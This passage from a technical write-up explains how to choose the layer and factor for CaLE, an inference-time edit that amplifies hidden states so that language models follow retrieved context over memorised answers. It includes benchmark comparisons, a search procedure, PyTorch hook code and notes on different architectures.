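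For all four models tested on NQ-Swap, the labelled method chose an earlier layer than on any other dataset, at 47% to 69% of the model's depth compared with 69% to 94% elsewhere. For Llama2-7B, the best layer fell from 26 on NQ to 15 on NQ-Swap. The two datasets use the same questions, and the factor was the same, so the most likely reason is the conflict with memory.

The toy example suggests that when later layers promote a memorised answer, it helps to make the edit before they begin. On NQ, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, or the memory is missing, so there is less to gain and more to lose from weakening the layers between 15 and 26. The unlabelled method largely misses this difference. It chose the same layer on NQ and NQ-Swap for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, probably because it measures only how much the passage changes the state, and not what later layers will do to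 it.

The earliest layer suitable for the edit should depend on where retrieval ends. On NQ-Swap, the layers chosen using labels were 19 for Llama3.1-8B and 29 for Gemma2-9B, shortly after the layers where answers appeared in the study of sycophantic agreement discussed earlier (17 and 28). The method without labels chose layer 25 for Gemma, which is too early by that measure. Mistral doesn't fit the pattern, since the layer chosen using labels was 15 and retrieval came after layer 17. The comparison is rough because the sycophancy study used instruction-tuned models and different questions.

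### What the missing labels cost

The next table compares CaLE-A's test scores, first for the layer chosen with labels and then for the layer chosen without them. Scores are exact match, except for StrategyQA, which uses accuracy.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 78.19 / 78.19 | 80.44 / 79.79 | 80.69 / 80.69 | 79.94 / 79.75 | 0.21 |
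| NQ-Swap | 63.83 / 58.78 | 60.52 / 53.63 | 58.58 / 53.38 | 63.03 / 52.33 | 6.96 |
| SQuAD | 64.62 / 63.59 | 67.38 / 67.38 | 66.42 / 65.82 | 67.92 / 64.92 | 1.16 |
| StrategyQA | 83.16 / 82.91 | 88.11 / 88.56 | 89.16 / 88.71 | 90.41 / 90.47 | 0.05 |

On CounterFact the gap was 1.23 points for Llama3.1-8B and zero for the other two models, where both methods chose the same layer.

Choosing the layer without labels lowers scores only slightly, except on NQ-Swap. There, scores fall by 5 to 11 points, leaving only a third to a half of the improvement over the unedited model. This weakness matters because NQ-Swap tests conflicts between the document and the model's memory, the problem that motivates the method.

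How far the edit moves between layers is a poor predictor of how much the score changes. Mistral-7B lost 0.45 points on StrategyQA when the edit moved eight layers, from 22 to 30, while Gemma2-9B lost 10.70 points on NQ-Swap when the edit moved four layers, from 29 to 25.

Choosing the layer without labels sometimes gives a higher score than choosing it with them. With CaLE-A this happened twice, both times on StrategyQA and by less than half a point. With CaLE-R it happened three times and by more: Llama2-7B scored 82.74 without labels and 81.26 with them on StrategyQA, Llama3.1-8B scored 79.74 and 78.29 on NQ, and Mistral-7B scored 65.72 and 64.12 on SQuAD. A labelled search can give a lower score because the best layer on 500 examples may not be the best on the test set.

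Another, simpler explanation may be that Yuan and colleagues selected the layer with CaLE-A and it did not suit CaLE-R. They list one layer per model and dataset, without separate choices for the two forms. However, Gemma2-9B has identical CaLE-R scores on NQ for the labelled and unlabelled choices, in both exact match and F1, although the listed layers are 32 and 39. This is hard to explain if both forms used the listed layers.

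The labelled method's advantage on NQ-Swap depends on its 500 labelled examples also coming from NQ-Swap, where the reference answers are the substituted ones. A team that tuned Llama2-7B on ordinary NQ questions would have chosen layer 26, as the unlabelled method did, and lost the same five points on conflicting documents. Yuan and colleagues don't report how a layer chosen on one dataset performs on another. Until someone tests this, the safest validation set contains conflicting and agreeing documents in the proportions the system will encounter.

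### Layer sensitivity in other kinds of edit

Three studies from 2026 also found that whether an edit helps can depend on the layer. None of them multiplies the whole hidden state, so their best layers do not apply to CaLE.

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) amplified MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. At each layer, the method multiplied the 100 most active neurons by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. Editing one layer at a time improved validation accuracy for 21 of the 36 layers, with the largest gain, 1.17 points, at layer 18. Editing those 21 layers together raised test accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, but editing all 36 lowered it to 29.41%.

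The count of 21 is weak evidence, because an edit with no real effect would also raise the score at about half the layers by chance. The comparison on test questions is stronger evidence, since leaving out 15 layers changed the score by 3.51 points. It also suggests that gains from different layers don't add together, since editing all 21 layers scored barely higher than editing layer 18 alone had in validation. CaLE-A edits only one layer, and this result gives little reason to expect much from editing more.

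Editing early layers can do much more damage than lowering a score by a few points. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, tried to stop LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, from mentioning objects that aren't there. They added steering vectors to the MLP outputs of four neighbouring layers at a time, at a deliberately high strength. At layers 1–4 and 6–9, the model repeated itself uncontrollably, at 278 to 587 times its normal rate. At layers 11–14, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.6% to 18.8% with one vector and to 35.4% with another. From layer 16 onwards, the edit had almost no effect.

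That last result seems to conflict with CaLE, which works best on CounterFact from layer 20 onwards. The difference between adding and multiplying may explain this. An added vector of fixed length loses influence as the residual stream grows, as do ordinary writes to the stream, whereas the change made by multiplying grows with it. Steering results are therefore a poor guide to the upper limit for amplification, although the damage they show in shallow layers is consistent with the Llama2-7B sweep.

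Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared rules for picking a layer. They gave LLaMA-3-8B questions that require two facts, once with the intermediate fact spelled out and once without it, then added the difference between the two hidden states to the run without the fact. They chose the layer where a lens showed that spelling out the fact most increased the probability of the answer. This rule is much like CaLE's unlabelled rule, except that it uses the known answer.

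The table compares the ordinary logit lens with two lenses that include a trained correction for each layer. It shows how much of the largest possible gain each choice achieved when the added vector was two or four times its natural size. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Lens | Layer chosen | Twice the natural size | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, compact | 19 | 100% | 60.8% |
| Trained, full-size | 22 | 77.1% | 58.7% |
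| Logit lens | 31 | 82.3% | 34.2% |

Selecting the layer with the logit lens gave the last layer, including in the 70-billion-parameter model. That layer would be useless for amplification. Anyone who computes CaLE's divergence with the logit lens should check whether the curve rises all the way to the last layer.

The best layer also depended on the strength of the edit. It was the last layer at natural size, layer 19 at twice that size, and layer 17 at four times that size. If amplification behaves similarly, a layer selected with α = 3 may be wrong for α = 5, so the search would need to be repeated for each new factor.

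In a separate experiment on toxic language, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the places where a lens detected a behaviour most clearly were often bad places to change it. Across types of component in the 8-billion-parameter model, the rankings for detection and for successful editing had a correlation of −0.43. Researchers can still use the logit lens to shortlist layers for CaLE, but they have to test the edit to choose among them.

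### Searching with fewer runs

The broad plateau in the Llama2-7B sweep suggests a smaller search than trying all 31 layers. One could test layers 13, 16, 19, 22, 25 and 28 of a 32-layer model, then the layers next to the best two. With 500 examples, this requires generating at most 5,000 answers instead of 15,500. The grid should start near the middle layers because the best layers for conflicting documents were as early as 15.

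If several layers are practically tied, their scores on conflicting documents and on ordinary questions can break the tie. Without labels, the divergence rule is a reasonable default for documents that mostly agree with the model's memory. For documents that contradict that memory, even a hundred labelled conflicts would probably be worth collecting. On NQ-Swap, the layer chosen with labels beat the one chosen by the divergence rule by at least five points for every model. That gap is larger than the sampling error of a hundred-question set if the two layers disagree on only a few percent of questions.

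## Choosing the factor

In the Llama2-7B sweep on CounterFact, Yuan and colleagues got their best results with factors between about 4 and 6. All the curves converged at around 70% exact match in layers 20 to 25, so the factor mattered mostly outside that range. The 70% is approximate, since a factor of 5 at layer 25 scored 74.98% in the main test, and factors could still differ by a few points within those layers.

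In their main tests, Yuan and colleagues used a factor of 5 for CounterFact and 3 for the other datasets, with the same values for every model. They call the factor, α, a fixed hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen before the run, but they don't explain how they chose these values. A factor of 5 is consistent with the Llama2-7B curves. They don't say whether those curves came from the test questions. If they did, the CounterFact scores would be slightly too high. They report only a factor of 3 for the other datasets, so it could be too high or too low for NQ-Swap.

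### What each factor leaves to the later layers

By the division rule derived earlier, amplifying by α leaves every later write with 1/α of its normal weight relative to the hidden state.

| α | Weight left to later writes | Drop from the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 2 | 50% | 17 |
| 3 | 33% | 17 |
| 4 | 25% | 8 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 6 | 17% | 3 |
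| 10 | 10% | 7 |
| no limit | 0% | 10 |

Raising the factor from 1 to 2 removes half of the later layers' original weight, while raising it from 5 to 6 removes a thirtieth of it. Factors of 4, 5 and 6 therefore make similar edits, and it isn't surprising that they give similar scores.

Returns also diminish because the easiest errors are corrected first. Each error has its own threshold, estimated earlier as 1 + d/m, at which the context's answer becomes the most likely. Suppose five errors have thresholds of 1.5, 2, 2.8, 6 and 21. A factor of 3 corrects three of them, a factor of 5 corrects no more, and a factor of 7 corrects one more. But some correct answers depend on the later layers suppressing a wrong word, and each of these becomes an error at its own threshold. The best factor is roughly where new errors begin to outnumber new corrections.

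Early exit, the limiting case of amplification, shows what happens at the far end of the range. The table compares exact match on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited (α = 1) | CaLE-A (α = 5) | Early exit (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.32 | 74.98 | 70.76 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.72 | 73.91 | 67.52 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 57.67 | 79.21 | 71.91 |

Yuan and colleagues used the best-performing layer for early exit, so an unlimited factor at CaLE's own layer should do no better than early exit did. Scores must therefore fall by roughly four to seven points at some factor above 5. Part of the loss is on questions that the model can answer without the context, where Llama2-7B scored 90.90 unedited, 91.30 with CaLE-A and 86.86 with early exit.

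### Searching for the layer and factor together

The same factor can be a mild edit at one layer and a drastic one at another, because its effect depends on how large the later writes are relative to the hidden state. Suppose the writes after layer 15 add up to three times the length of the hidden state at that layer, and the writes after layer 26 add up to half the length of the hidden state at layer 26. A factor of 5 reduces these ratios to 0.6 and 0.1. Reaching 0.1 at layer 15 would take a factor of 30.

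Searching for the layer at one fixed factor can therefore reject a good layer. In the Google and Apple example, the state is (1.6, 0.5) just after retrieval and (2, 1) a few layers later. Add the filler word "the", which scores 2.2 at both layers and loses 3 points in the layers after them. If the writes stay fixed, the model answers "Google" under these conditions:

- just after retrieval, for factors between about 2.4 and 4;
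- at the later layer, for factors between 2.5 and 10.

A search over layers with α fixed at 5 would reject the first layer because the model answers "the". With α fixed at 2.45, the search would reject the second layer because the model still answers "Apple". A search that also varies α finds that either layer works at α = 3.

The same uncertainty affects the NQ-Swap results, because Yuan and colleagues compared layers 15 and 26 of Llama2-7B only at α = 3. A larger factor at layer 26 might have reduced the five-point gap between the layers, and a smaller factor at layer 15 might have widened it.

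Factors don't transfer between methods either. In Resonant Context Anchoring, which multiplies value vectors, a gain of about 1.2 helped but 1.6 hurt. In CaLE-R, adding one copy of the hidden state already halves the weight of what later layers write, so a milder setting requires adding a fraction of a copy.

The strength used for a steering vector varies between models. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) changed the toxicity or emotion of generated text by adding a vector of length 1, multiplied by α. They settled on an α of 2 to 2.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2 2B. Part of this gap is probably because the same added length has less effect on a longer activation. Multiplying the hidden state avoids that problem because the change is proportional to the state's length, but models still differ in how much their later layers add to the state.

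### Factors below one

Factors below one strengthen the later writes, and a factor of 0.1 multiplies their relative weight by ten. CaLE's experiments did not test this range. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) multiplied hidden states by 0.1 to test whether states with a large norm (length) are especially important for reasoning. They shrank the states whose norm exceeded a threshold at each layer in the last quarter of five Qwen3 models and two Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they shrank the states of the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random.

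The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Tokens shrunk at each layer | Qwen3-14B, high norm | Qwen3-14B, random | Llama-8B, high norm | Llama-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.13 | 96.13 | 88.34 | 88.34 |
| 0.5% | 92.34 | 95.07 | 87.72 | 88.08 |
| 1% | 86.05 | 90.32 | 84.88 | 86.11 |
| 5% | 33.60 | 61.33 | 80.14 | 85.90 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 2.20 | 72.83 | 82.71 |

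Shrinking high-norm states did more damage at every level, although the Llama model was much less sensitive. The random version edits more tokens than the percentages suggest, because it draws new tokens at each layer. With ten edited layers and a 5% chance at each, it edits about 40% of tokens at least once.

Zhang and colleagues also show two outputs for a word problem about three friends sharing money. Shrinking 271 randomly chosen tokens out of 2,048 filled the text with stray characters, but the text still reached the right total of $120. Shrinking 91 high-norm tokens made the text break down before it reached an answer.

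They conclude that the norm is functionally tied to reasoning. However, the next sublayer normalises its input, which cancels a factor of 0.1 as well as a factor of 5. If the experiment had also multiplied every later write to the same token by 0.1, the output would have stayed practically the same. The damage must therefore occur because the later writes become ten times larger relative to the state and outweigh what it already contained.

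Shrinking the states of high-norm tokens did more harm than shrinking those of random tokens, which is unexpected. Suppose states shrink to a tenth of their length and later writes have a length of 10. A state of length 100 shrinks to 10, equal to the writes, while a state of length 40 shrinks to 4, making the writes 2.5 times as long as the state. The longer state should therefore change direction less. High-norm tokens may do more harm when shrunk because they matter more to the reasoning. In the later layers of Qwen3-8B, many of them were connecting words such as "if", "so" and "but". They may also receive larger writes. The reported comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

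The experiment confirms that late layers depend on the balance between the existing state and new writes, but it doesn't show that shifting the balance the other way would help. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that strengthens high-norm states by adding a similar state from earlier in the same output. With Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 60.00% to 66.67%. But the score fell from 28.80 to 25.24 on NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without a document, and from 68.20 to 67.00 on PubMedQA, which supplies a medical text. Strengthening these states evidently doesn't generally improve question answering.

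A factor of 0.5 or 0.8 may be worth testing if the context's answer appears only in the last few layers. These results give no reason to try 0.1.

### Fluency limits in additive steering

Exact match on answers of a few words is a poor test of whether amplification makes longer text worse. Studies of additive steering, which changes h to h + αv, measure the quality of longer text more directly. Eshraghi and colleagues generated up to 128 tokens at a range of strengths. As strength increased, the effect on toxicity or emotion grew and then levelled off. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, was stable at low strengths but then rose sharply, along with repetition. They chose strengths just below the point where this rise began. A team using amplification for long answers could do the same, even if exact match on short answers keeps improving at higher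 factors.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why only a limited range of steering strengths is useful. They analysed a simplified model in which each concept corresponds to a separate set of words. As steering towards a concept becomes stronger, the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it, so there is a range where the target words are becoming more likely and the distribution has not yet concentrated on a few of them. Experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

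The peaks also occur at different strengths in different contexts, so a single fixed strength is always a compromise. The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes a related adjustment for individual tokens, steering a state more strongly if it already points along the target direction and less if the two are nearly unrelated. A fixed amplification factor is also a compromise, because the threshold 1 + d/m differs from question to question. But calculating the threshold requires the right answer, which a working system doesn't have.

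Too strong a steering vector is likely to do more damage than too large an amplification factor at a well-chosen layer. As α grows in h + αv, the sum increasingly points along v, and the prompt loses its influence on that state. The limit of amplification, however, still depends on the prompt, and the early-exit scores above show that this limit can be useful for short answers.

Some limits on steering don't depend on the direction chosen. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, steered four models towards 50 concepts and repeated the edits with random directions. They measured which words gained probability and had a language model rate the text's fluency from 0 to 1. As long as fluency stayed at 0.8 or above, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. Other words gained substantially only at strengths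 of 10 or more, with fluency below 0.6, and mainly in Llama and Mistral.

Random directions followed the same pattern, so the pattern seems to come mostly from the context and not from the concept vector. Vectors computed from examples of a concept still had 90.4% more influence on the output than random ones of the same length. For knowledge conflicts, this suggests checking that the context's answer has some probability in the unedited output. If it has almost none, a factor large enough to produce it may also damage the rest of the text.

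Pure multiplication has no separate direction to randomise, but amplifying a randomly chosen layer can serve as a similar control. In the Llama2-7B sweep, amplifying early layers hurt performance, which suggests that the benefit depends on what the state contains at the chosen layer, not just on making it larger.

### Why restoring the norm cancels the edit

Many steering methods restore the hidden state's original length after changing its direction. Eshraghi and colleagues use the formula

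h″ = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖,

where h is the original state, h′ is the edited one and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For a steering vector this keeps the change in direction. For pure multiplication, h′ = αh, so with α > 0

h″ = αh · ‖h‖ / (α‖h‖) = h.

Amplification changes only the length of a hidden state, so restoring the original length cancels the edit completely. Rotation methods have the same result. *Angular Steering* (2025) turns the state within a two-dimensional plane, and the rotation procedure in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* scales the state to length 1, rotates it and restores its length. Amplification has a rotation angle of zero, so these methods leave the state unchanged. Steering code adapted for CaLE therefore needs norm preservation turned off, as well as a check that α = 5 gives different output scores from α = 1.

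The code can also restore the scale several layers later. If it multiplies the state by α at layer l and divides it by α at layer k, the writes between those layers keep only 1/α of their weight, while later writes have their full weight. This could suit a model whose middle layers promote the memorised answer but whose last layers are needed for fluent wording. Yuan and colleagues did not test this version.

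Researchers disagree about whether steering should preserve the norm of the activations. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports much better results with a norm-preserving rotation, and argues that changing the norm disrupts the model's activations, especially in small models. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), however, strictly preserving the norm sometimes made strongly steered text much less fluent. Allowing the norm to increase modestly reduced perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8, with little change in the intended effect.

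That increase is a small amplification. Making a steered state 20% longer without changing its direction is the same as multiplying it by 1.2, which leaves what later layers add with 83% of its relative weight. CaLE multiplies the state's length by three or five and still improves short answers, so a longer state does not by itself make a model fail. The effect of such large factors on fluency in long answers has not been measured.

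The fluency gains from norm preservation are also hard to isolate. Eshraghi and colleagues reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 in one setting, but they combined norm preservation with a limit on the steered feature and a penalty for repeated words. The limit and the penalty could account for much of the improvement.

### A search procedure

1. Decide which tokens the edit will multiply, and keep the prompt format and generation settings fixed. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rose when they steered fewer tokens, so a factor tuned on every token may be too weak for an edit to the last token alone.

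2. Set aside a test set before trying any edits. Use separate questions for the search, such as 500 with known answers. Both sets should contain agreeing and conflicting documents in realistic proportions.

3. Estimate the useful range from unedited runs. At each candidate layer, use 1 + d/m to count how many errors each factor should correct and how many correct answers it should lose. These counts are approximate because the later writes change after the edit.

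4. Try a coarse grid of factors and layers. Factors of 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10 cover most of the range of remaining weights. For a 32-layer model, combine them with the six layers of the coarse search described earlier. On 200 of the search questions, these 30 combinations and the unedited model require 6,200 answers.

5. Search more finely around the best result, using all 500 questions. If a factor of 3 at layer 19 scores best, try 2.5, 3 and 4 at layers 18, 19 and 20. These nine combinations require 4,500 answers, for a total of 10,700, which is still fewer than trying every layer at a single factor. If 10 scores best, also test early exit, which may do as well and saves computing time.

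6. At the best layer, choose the smallest factor whose score is within one standard error of the best. Compare factors only within that layer, because a smaller factor at an earlier layer can weaken more of the model's computation. If b questions are right only with the best factor and c only with the smaller one, the difference over N questions is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/N. Suppose a factor of 5 answers 20 questions correctly that a factor of 3 gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 15. With 500 questions, the difference is 1.0 percentage point and the standard error is 1.2 points. The factor of 3 is the better choice because it leaves the later layers a third of their weight instead of a fifth.

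7. Run the chosen setting and the unedited model once on the test set, along with the tests for side effects described later. The upward bias in the search score grows with the number of settings. If 30 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of one point, the winner would appear about two points better than it really was. If the improvement on the test set is no larger than its standard error, keep the unedited model.

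## Putting the edit into a running model

PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, lets a program attach a forward hook to any part of a model. The hook is a function that runs each time that part finishes, and the value it returns replaces the part's output. This one multiplies the hidden state after the 25th layer by 5:

```python
alpha = 5.0
layer = model.model.layers[24]      # the 25th layer: the list starts at 0

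def amplify(module, inputs, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):   # some versions return a tuple
        return (alpha * output[0],) + output[1:]
    return alpha * output

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(amplify)
try:
    answer = model.generate(**prompt)
finally:
    handle.remove()                 # back to the unedited model
```

CaLE-R needs one hook to save the output of layer l, and a hook on each of the next n layers to add the saved state to that layer's output.

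### Common slips

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states with the token embeddings at position 0, so position 25 is the output of `layers[24]`. Someone who finds layer 25 with the logit lens and then hooks `layers[25]` edits one layer too late. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether their layer numbers start at 0 or 1, so anyone reproducing their scores should try both.

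A hook on `layers[24].mlp` multiplies only the MLP's output, an edit that brought almost no improvement in the Llama2-7B sweep. The same mistake is easier to miss in vLLM, a popular serving system, where a Llama layer returns two tensors: the MLP's output and the residual stream before that output is added. The next layer adds them together. The hook above would multiply only the first tensor, so in vLLM it has to multiply both.

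Running a notebook cell twice installs two hooks, and the factor becomes 25. Removing the second one leaves the first in place.

A few measurements on a pre-norm model catch all of these errors. With α = 1, the logits should not change. With α = 5, the state entering the 26th layer should be exactly five times as long as it is without the edit. The 26th layer's attention write should stay the same apart from rounding, and its MLP write should change.

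### Which tokens to multiply, and when

The hook above multiplies the hidden state of every token that passes through the layer. The first pass processes the whole prompt. Each later pass processes only one new token, because the model doesn't process the earlier tokens again. It stores their value vectors at every layer, along with their keys, which determine how much attention each token gets.

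Qasim and colleagues showed that keys and values are fixed functions of the normalised residual stream. When they deleted the stored keys and values and recomputed them, six models generated exactly the same tokens as before. Multiplying a token's state at layer l therefore leaves its key and value at layer l + 1 unchanged but alters those from layer l + 2 upwards. The altered keys and values stay in the cache after the hook is removed.

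An edit made only while the model reads the prompt can therefore affect the whole answer. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) skipped one layer during prompt reading and then let generation run normally. The writes of later layers still changed during generation, most when the skipped layer was in the middle of the stack. Skipping a layer is a harsher edit than shrinking its write, so this result shows that the effect can carry over into generation but gives little evidence of its size in CaLE.

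| Tokens multiplied | Where later writes shrink | Whose stored keys and values change |
|---|---|---|
| All, throughout | Everywhere | Every token's |
| Last prompt token and each generated token | At every step that chooses a word | Those tokens' only |
| Last prompt token only | At the first word of the answer | One token's |
| The document's tokens only | In the document | The document's |

Multiplying only the hidden states of the document's tokens is a poor way to apply CaLE. The late layers' updates to the last token keep their full weight, so they can still replace "Google" with "Apple".

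Yuan and colleagues don't specify which tokens' hidden states they multiply, and their paper doesn't link to code. They describe CaLE as a "one-time intervention" during inference and leave continuous intervention for future work. This could mean that they edit once, while the model reads the prompt, or that they edit one layer on every forward pass. If both versions multiply the hidden states of the same prompt tokens, they produce the same first token, but later tokens can differ.

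Steering methods have mostly edited hidden states continuously during generation. For example, the steering baseline in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds its vector at each new token, which the paper describes as current best practice. The more recent *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) instead allows a fixed number of edits per answer and uses feedback from the answer so far to decide where to make them.

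*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on timing. It compares steering at every generated token with steering only over a short span that begins with the last prompt token, using Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer-formatting tasks. Spans of one or five tokens often kept much of the effect and reduced accuracy on other tests less. Steering at the start also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after long reasoning.

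Their result may not carry over to amplification. A response that begins with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, but the first piece of an unfamiliar name doesn't determine the rest. Ruscio and Thompson's first-step edit, described earlier, usually failed to produce a correct full answer.

Raising α can't make up for editing fewer tokens in the way that stronger steering can. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for replacing weak steering at many tokens with strong steering at one. If the steered tokens together receive attention of 0.5 and the chosen token receives 0.1, that token needs five times the strength. A larger α can only push the later writes at one token towards zero, and it doesn't change the writes at the others.

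A reasonable starting point is to multiply the hidden states of the last prompt token and every generated token. This weakens the late layers wherever the model chooses a word and leaves the document's keys and values unchanged. Multiplying the hidden states of all tokens should give similar results in the upper half of the stack, where later tokens depend little on further processing of earlier ones. The difference could be larger at layer 15, the best layer for Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap. Comparing the two versions on the validation questions takes little compute.

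Selecting the last token in code has its own traps:

- If a batch has padding on the right, the last position of a short prompt is padding.
- Some servers split long prompts into chunks, and the hook then multiplies the last token of every chunk.
- With key and value storage turned off, the model reprocesses the whole text at each step, and earlier answer tokens lose their edit.

Servers also reuse stored keys and values when two requests begin with the same document. If the first request ran without the edit, the second reuses unedited keys and values, so the store needs clearing whenever α changes.

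### The same edit without a hook

Multiplying the state at layer l by α has the same effect as dividing everything later layers add to it by α. The edit can therefore be made permanent by dividing two weight matrices by α in each layer after l: the attention sublayer's output matrix and the MLP's second matrix (`o_proj` and `down_proj` in Llama's code). An edit at layer 25 of 32 changes 14 matrices.

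If these matrices have biases, as in GPT-2, the biases need dividing too. Otherwise the write becomes Wx/α + b, and the bias is α times too large. The query, key, value and gate matrices must stay as they are, because changing them alters what the sublayer computes, not just the size of its output. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, every expert's second matrix needs dividing.

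Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which cancels any division of the matrices, so the division has to go into the output normaliser's learned weights instead. Gemma's code stores each weight as w and multiplies by 1 + w, so the new stored value is (1 + w)/α − 1. With w = 0.5 and α = 3, this is −0.5, which gives the intended multiplier of 0.5. Dividing w itself by 3 would give a multiplier of about 1.17.

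The weight version is safer in 16-bit floating point, because the residual stream never grows beyond its usual size. It is also safer on servers that compile the model and skip hooks, and no request can run half edited. However, it affects every token on every pass, and switching it off requires a second copy of the weights. Multiplying the matrices by 5 again would leave rounding errors, so it is better to reload the originals. (Factors of 2 and 4 avoid this, since dividing by a power of two is normally exact.)

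You can also check the two versions against each other by comparing their logits, which should be nearly identical in 32-bit precision when the hook multiplies all tokens. If they aren't, one version has a bug or the rule doesn't hold for the model's architecture.

### Which architectures the rule covers

The rule covers pre-norm models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen3. It also covers Gemma 3, which, according to besthub.dev's *What Sets the Latest LLMs Apart?*, has RMSNorm both before and after each sublayer. The second normalisation doesn't affect the rule, because α has already disappeared from the sublayer's input. Yuan and colleagues found gains on Gemma2-9B, which has the same arrangement.

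The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 does not normalise the inputs to its sublayers. According to *Deep Dive · Architecture Analysis*, it instead normalises each sublayer's output, as well as the queries and keys inside attention. If the edit multiplies all tokens by α, attention still follows the rule. Normalisation removes the factor from the queries and keys. The values grow by α, but normalising the sublayer's output removes that growth.

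The MLPs are an exception to this rule. Each neuron passes a number z through the gate function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27. When the stream is five times as long, the gate function receives 5 and −5 and returns 4.97 and −0.03. The negative output therefore shrinks from over a third of the positive output's size to less than a hundredth. The output normaliser restores the size of the write but not its direction. Dividing the output normalisers' weights by α would avoid this distortion, so it would be the cleaner edit to try in OLMo 2.

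**Normalised streams.** *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) compares two research models that normalise the stream itself. The first, nGPT, rescales the stream to length 1 after every update, so the hook weakens only the next attention write, and later writes have their full weight. The second, the paper's own anGPT, replaces the rescaling with fixed constants, so the amplification persists, but its MLPs take the raw stream as input, as in OLMo 2. It also has no normalisation before the output matrix, so its logits grow with α. A model of this kind could become as overconfident as Yuan and colleagues' entropy proof predicts.

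**Several residual streams.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. So does Tencent's Hy4, which has four according to Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*. With the streams as the rows of a matrix X, a sublayer F updates them by

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X).

A combines the streams into one vector for the sublayer to read, C distributes the sublayer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. In DeepSeek-V4, every row and column of B sums to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their sum.

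If the edit multiplies all the streams by α, the sublayer's normalisation cancels the factor, B carries the amplified streams forward, and the new write counts for 1/α as much relative to them, as usual. This requires A, B and C to stay the same. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains that they depend on the input, so the model must compute them from a normalised copy of the streams. Multiplying a single stream changes what the sublayer reads, and B then spreads the amplification to the others. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts methods for removing and transplanting activations to multi-stream models, which may help identify what each stream contains.

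Looped models run some of their layers several times per token. Raschka lists one from November 2026 with 24 distinct layers and 48 layer applications per token. The first six and last six layers run once, and the twelve in between run three times. A hook on layer 10 multiplies the state on all three passes unless the code tracks which pass is running. The weight version of the edit always affects all three, because they share the same matrices. An edit within the last six layers avoids the problem because those layers run only once.

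**Gemma 4.** Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* reports two changes in Gemma 4. Some layers reuse the keys and values of others, which is compatible with the rule and means the edit alters fewer keys and values. Each layer also has extra embeddings. Anything these add to the stream after layer l is another write, which the weight version has to divide by α. If the model computes that addition from the raw stream, the rule is no longer exact.

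| Design | Examples | Does the 1/α rule hold? | Tested with CaLE by Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised input | Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 | Yes | Llama 2, 3.1 and 3.2; Mistral |
| Normalised input and output | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | Yes | Gemma 2 |
| Raw input, normalised output | OLMo 2 | Not in the MLPs | No |
| Normalised stream | nGPT | For one write only | No |
| Several streams | DeepSeek-V4, Hy4 | If all streams are multiplied and the mixing ignores scale | No |
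| Looped layers | The 24-layer model above | Only if the edit applies to a single pass | No |

For the designs in the last four rows, the case for amplification rests on arithmetic alone.

### Number formats and massive activations

Models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, and one of these, float16, can't hold a number larger than 65,504. If a hidden state has an entry of 15,000, multiplying it by 5 gives 75,000, which float16 replaces with infinity. The next normalisation divides infinity by infinity and produces NaN ("not a number"). Any later token that attends to the affected token also gets NaN, so a single entry can ruin the whole answer.

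The other format, bfloat16, can store numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸ but keeps fewer digits. It stores 75,000 as 74,752, an error of 0.3%. Its rounding errors are proportional to the size of the number, so amplifying the state does not increase the relative error.

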